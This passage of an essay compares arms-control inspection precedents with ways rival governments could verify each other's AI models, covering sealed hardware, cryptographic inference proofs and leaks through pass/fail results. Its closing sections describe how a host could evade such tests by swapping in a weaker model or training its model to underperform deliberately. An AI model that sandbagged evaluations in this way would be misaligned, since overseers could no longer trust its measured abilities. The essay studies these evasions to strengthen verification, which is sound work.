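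AI testing could be safer for the host than UNSCOM or Open Skies in one respect, because testers who need only the model's answers do not have to enter the country. There would be no relay stations in which to hide antennas and no flight crew to watch, and the host could cut the connection at any time. The host is less protected if the testers want to retrain the model, install their own software or inspect the computers it runs on, because it then has to let in people or programs whose real purpose it may not be able to check.

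## How tests could be arranged to reveal less

The rules for UNMOVIC and Open Skies mostly limited what inspectors could bring and how they could use their findings. Governments can also design an inspection so that it answers one question and reveals little else. They worked on such inspections for chemical weapons and nuclear warheads long before anyone proposed that rivals test each other's AI systems.

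Managed access is inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The host may then cover equipment, log off its computers and remove sensitive papers. It may ask the inspectors to enter only some buildings, which they choose, and it may limit the analysis of samples to chemicals listed in the convention and their breakdown products. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

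Suppose inspectors suspect that a factory with a secret paint formula also makes nerve agent. The host could cover the mixing machines and let the inspectors swab the pipes, using an instrument that reports only matches with the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. The inspectors would learn whether nerve agent had passed through the pipes without learning anything about the paint. But no party demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have tried such inspections only in exercises.

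### Equipment with hidden functions

UNMOVIC planned to install and maintain its own equipment, which would make it harder for a government to hide anything inside. Checking a nuclear warhead is more difficult, because the host and the inspectors each have a reason to tamper with the same measuring device.

The plutonium in a warhead gives off gamma rays, and a full record of their energies could help a rival work out the design. An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors that would keep the record inside a closed box and show a green light if a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Britain and Norway began a project in 2007 that developed another such device.

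The host might rig a box it supplied to show green for a fake warhead, and the inspectors might make one they supplied secretly store the full record. One remedy is for the two sides to design the box together and build several copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. If the host rigged one copy in ten, there would be only a one in ten chance of the inspectors using it, and a host that rigged most of them would probably get caught. But the inspectors can never examine the copy that measured the warhead, because the host will not let them take it away in case it still holds secrets.

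Modern chips are also too complex to inspect fully. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and whose makers had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection.

AI models need far more powerful chips than that. The nearest AI counterpart to the box is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the owner should be unable to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that uses one to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The prototype works in five steps.

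1. The sealed area starts from published software and creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key, which never leaves the area, can unlock it.
2. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software that is running, and both sides compare this with the version they approved.
3. The host sends its model and the tester sends its questions and marking program, all encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
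4. The sealed area runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs and publishes a second statement, which ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The sealed area ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while a graphics chip outside it produced 202. At the prices they used, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost outside it. They expect that graphics chips with sealed memory could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

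They also had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed area. On a general knowledge test, the compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. A government that tested only a compressed copy of a rival's model could therefore underestimate the original, even if the rival was honest.

Both sides must trust the company that makes the sealed hardware, in this case Amazon. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that they rely on the maker's secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from a running computer. Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the main products that Schnabl and colleagues discuss, are all American. China would therefore face the same problem as the warhead inspectors, because the other side's companies would supply the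 hardware. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let each government rely on the result it trusted most. But it would make leaks more likely, because a break in any one system could expose both the model and the questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sealed computing as potentially very useful for checking such agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They think engineers could design and test a stronger version within two years, in which each AI chip has a guard processor beside it and a casing that destroys the chip if someone opens it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using chips of this kind to confirm that a model met agreed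 test requirements without revealing its exact results. If such chips were scarce, governments could reserve them for testing finished models.

### One state controlling the raw data

UNSCOM got only the parts of the Iraqi intercepts that Washington chose to return, while under Open Skies the country being overflown got its own copy of the pictures. An AI tester who questions a model on the host's computers sees every answer but cannot tell whether it came from the model the host named. A cryptographic proof can show that the answers came from that model without the host having to hand it over.

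On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype for making such proofs, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The host publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After the model answers a question, the host computes a proof that the answer follows from those weights. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

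Proofs of this kind generally express the model's calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail a check at points chosen at random from a huge range. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights secret.

Demonstrations reported only two months earlier were much smaller. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that they required too much extra computing to be used on the largest models. The same month, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reported a single run, on a model with 70 billion weights, that proved only a sample of the model's calculations.

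FlashProve worked on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one high-end graphics chip processed about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. The commitment took 39 minutes to make and covered about 16 million requests.

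Making the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary processing of the same text. That would probably be impractical for a company serving millions of customers, but it might be feasible under a testing agreement. The hypothetical test in the previous section needed about 150,000 attempts. If each used 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce the proofs for all of them in about 16 days.

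The length limit is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while an AI agent trying to break into a computer network may work for hours and produce far more text. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the system hides the model's weights but not its design, and that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

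FlashProve also proves answers from a special version of the model, which calculates with whole numbers and always picks its answers in the same way. Ordinary systems round their calculations differently and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's first choices, and none matched at every word. A government could therefore prove its answers in a test while using a slightly different version for everything else.

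Song, an independent researcher, has tried to prove directly that ordinary replies were computed correctly, by checking a random sample of the calculations and allowing for normal rounding. His fullest demonstrations used much smaller models, and at the standard settings a host could skip just under half the calculations and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculations would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

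The host still reads the tester's questions with either system. Sealed hardware hides them, but then neither side can study the answers if the result looks wrong, and specialists can't find the cause from a single score. The two sides could keep encrypted transcripts that open only with a key from each, although a host with something to hide would refuse to use its key.

### Staff who serve two employers

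The Amorim panel wanted the UN to employ the inspectors in Iraq directly, so that no government could order them to report back. For AI, this would mean a neutral testing body with its own evaluators and computers. The host would run its model on those computers under guard, the body's staff would give it the agreed tests, and the rival would learn only whether the model had passed. This is close to the neutral inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggested.

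Neutral staff would be as hard to recruit as they were for UNSCOM, because most people who know how to test advanced AI have worked for the companies or governments concerned. An evaluator could not memorise a model's weights but could remember a useful training method, which may take only one sentence to describe, and an employment contract would not remove that knowledge.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which American and Chinese inspectors would openly represent their governments rather than serve as neutral inspectors. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above a certain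 size. They could read the training code and data under supervision but could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Like the US–Soviet missile inspections, this arrangement removes the deception but still lets the inspectors go home and describe what they saw.

Scher and Thiergart mention the possibility of testing the models with another AI system that both governments trust. It could read everything and report one answer, and the two sides could then delete it. But the governments would have to trust it first, and its maker could rig it, just as either side could rig a warhead detector.

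If each state tests its own models by shared methods, no foreign staff are present to gather intelligence. The two governments agree on what to test, how to run the tests and how to mark the answers, then test at home and exchange results. Allied governments have already shared testing software, but a rival has little reason to believe a result that the host produced alone. The host could make the result more credible by running the shared test on sealed hardware, or by attaching proofs to a sample of answers chosen by the rival after the test.

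### Secondary use, and how pass marks add up

A rule on how a government may use information is hard to enforce, as with the Open Skies photographs, so a better safeguard is to give the government less information. For example, a test could report only a result such as "pass" instead of handing over 150,000 full answers, which would be useful for training a competing model.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the tester chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose a model scores 63.7 out of 100 every time it takes a test. A tester who may ask only whether the model reaches a pass mark can still narrow down its score by setting a new mark after each result.

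| Answer | Pass mark | Result | What the tester now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | Pass | Between 50 and 100 |
| 2nd | 75 | Fail | Between 50 and 75 |
| 3rd | 62.5 | Pass | Between 62.5 and 75 |
| 4th | 68.75 | Fail | Between 62.5 and 68.75 |
| 10th | 63.77 | Fail | Between 63.67 and 63.77 |

Each answer halves the remaining range. After ten answers, the tester knows which of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parts of the scale contains the score, which is accurate to within a tenth of a point.

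If the tester had to name all ten pass marks beforehand and spaced them evenly, the answers would place the score in one of only 11 ranges, each about nine points wide. A single pass mark would give two ranges. The two sides therefore need to agree on a few pass marks in advance. They also need to fix the questions, because a tester who could set a series of one-question tests would learn how the model did on each question.

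The host should not see the questions early, or it could train its model to answer them. The tester can publish a fingerprint of the questions and the pass mark before the test. The host can't work out the questions from the fingerprint, but an auditor whom both sides trust could later use it to confirm that neither the questions nor the pass mark had changed. The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built automatically includes such a fingerprint in the signed result.

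Cryptographic proofs can also leak information gradually. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for openly available models. Its proofs reveal some information about the weights, so a company that used the system for a secret model would give the weights away after about 20,000 proofs. Song identifies a subtler leak, which arises when an honest host sometimes fails to produce a proof because of rounding. These failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, so someone who collects enough of them can learn about those calculations.

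Even if the pass marks are fixed, the one permitted answer can give a rival useful intelligence. If a model fails a test of its ability to break into power stations, the rival learns that the model poses less of a threat to its own power stations.

### Onward sharing and the draft agreement's data rule

Passing on a result does no harm if the host has already agreed to publish it, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, which puts each result in a public log. But an agreement between rivals would also produce material that neither wants to publish, so the agreement needs a rule on who receives that material.

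Under the one-way rule that the Amorim panel proposed in 1999, governments could give inspectors intelligence but get none back. The draft by Scher and colleagues does nearly the opposite. It would ban the largest training runs and set up a technical body to track AI chips and collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The body would pass everything to Washington and Beijing, since under Article X it "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC".

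Scher and colleagues argue that the two governments will insist on doing their own analysis to check compliance, and that separate analyses provide a backup if one misses something. The history of Iraq partly supports this. UNMOVIC's inspectors found no arsenal in 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may want to see the evidence as well as the inspectors' conclusions. Both governments would also receive the same material under the rule, whereas the United States and Russia no longer did after the United States left Open Skies.

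The one-way rule is better at limiting misuse. Article XII of the draft allows governments to use cyber attacks or military force as a last resort against a project that threatens to create superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox as a precedent. The technical body's records of where each country keeps its chips would help in choosing targets. The United States was accused of abusing inspection data in this way in Iraq, but under this draft it might be lawful. Baker offers some reassurance by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive.

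Other parts of the draft are hard to reconcile with the data rule. The technical body must keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless revealing them is strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre, the body would have to pass the report to Beijing, where officials might guess who had written it. It would also have to show Beijing any American tip about a site in China, so Washington would probably withhold its best tips. The body can also demand copies of models from the larger permitted training runs, so the data rule, read literally, would give each government the other's model weights. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, because they also want the body to see only what it needs.

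Direct inspection by both governments probably suits chip counts, which reveal little about how to build a model and which each government would want to check for itself. Test answers and model weights reveal much more, so a body that returns only agreed results seems safer for those.

### Sensors that improve under old rules

Russia's digital cameras met the Open Skies limit on sharpness, but software could get more information from their pictures than that limit was meant to allow. AI testers would have the same advantage if they kept thousands of transcripts, because they could study them again with newer tools.

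Sealed hardware has a safeguard similar to Open Skies certification. Any change to the test program changes its fingerprint, so the tester cannot introduce a new version without the host's approval. But a rule on what may leave the sealed area should remain effective longer than a rule on which tools a tester may use, because a single pass or fail contains no more information when the software improves.

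Limits on the models themselves can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If so, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computing when the limit was set. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. This would be faster than the Open Skies committee, which needed every party's consent, but changing a limit cannot take back transcripts that a tester already holds.

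### Whether a narrow result is easier to fake

The main objection to these arrangements is that the less a tester sees, the easier it is for the host to cheat. A host could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train the real one to do badly on the test. A tester with the weights and plenty of time might notice either trick, but one who receives only a pass or fail result probably would not.

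The usual way to detect whether a host has substituted a different model is to compare the models' fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart would check that the model in the test has the same code and weights as the one the host trained or put into use. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, every later answer to a customer can carry a signed statement that it came from the tested model. This works for a public chatbot, whose customers can check the statements, but an army that secretly uses a different model has no outside customers. To catch that, inspectors would have to enter the army's data centres and pick running copies at random, as chemical inspectors may pick buildings. The army would also have to show them all of its computers.

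Fingerprints and proofs do not help against deliberate underperformance, because the poor answers really do come from the right model. Song says his system does not protect against a model that cuts its own reasoning short. The best available countermeasure is to retrain the model briefly before testing it, which often worked in the password experiments. The two sides could do this inside sealed hardware, release only the score and erase the retrained copy, so the tester never controls a more dangerous model. Schnabl and colleagues think their design could support this retraining but have not tried it.

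People inside the host's programme may know about either trick. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower schemes to work well for many kinds of agreement. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. The draft treaty also provides for interviews, but lets the researcher's own government supervise them, which would make honest answers risky.

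A suspicious result could also lead to a fuller inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires all members of its own council to agree before an inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites.
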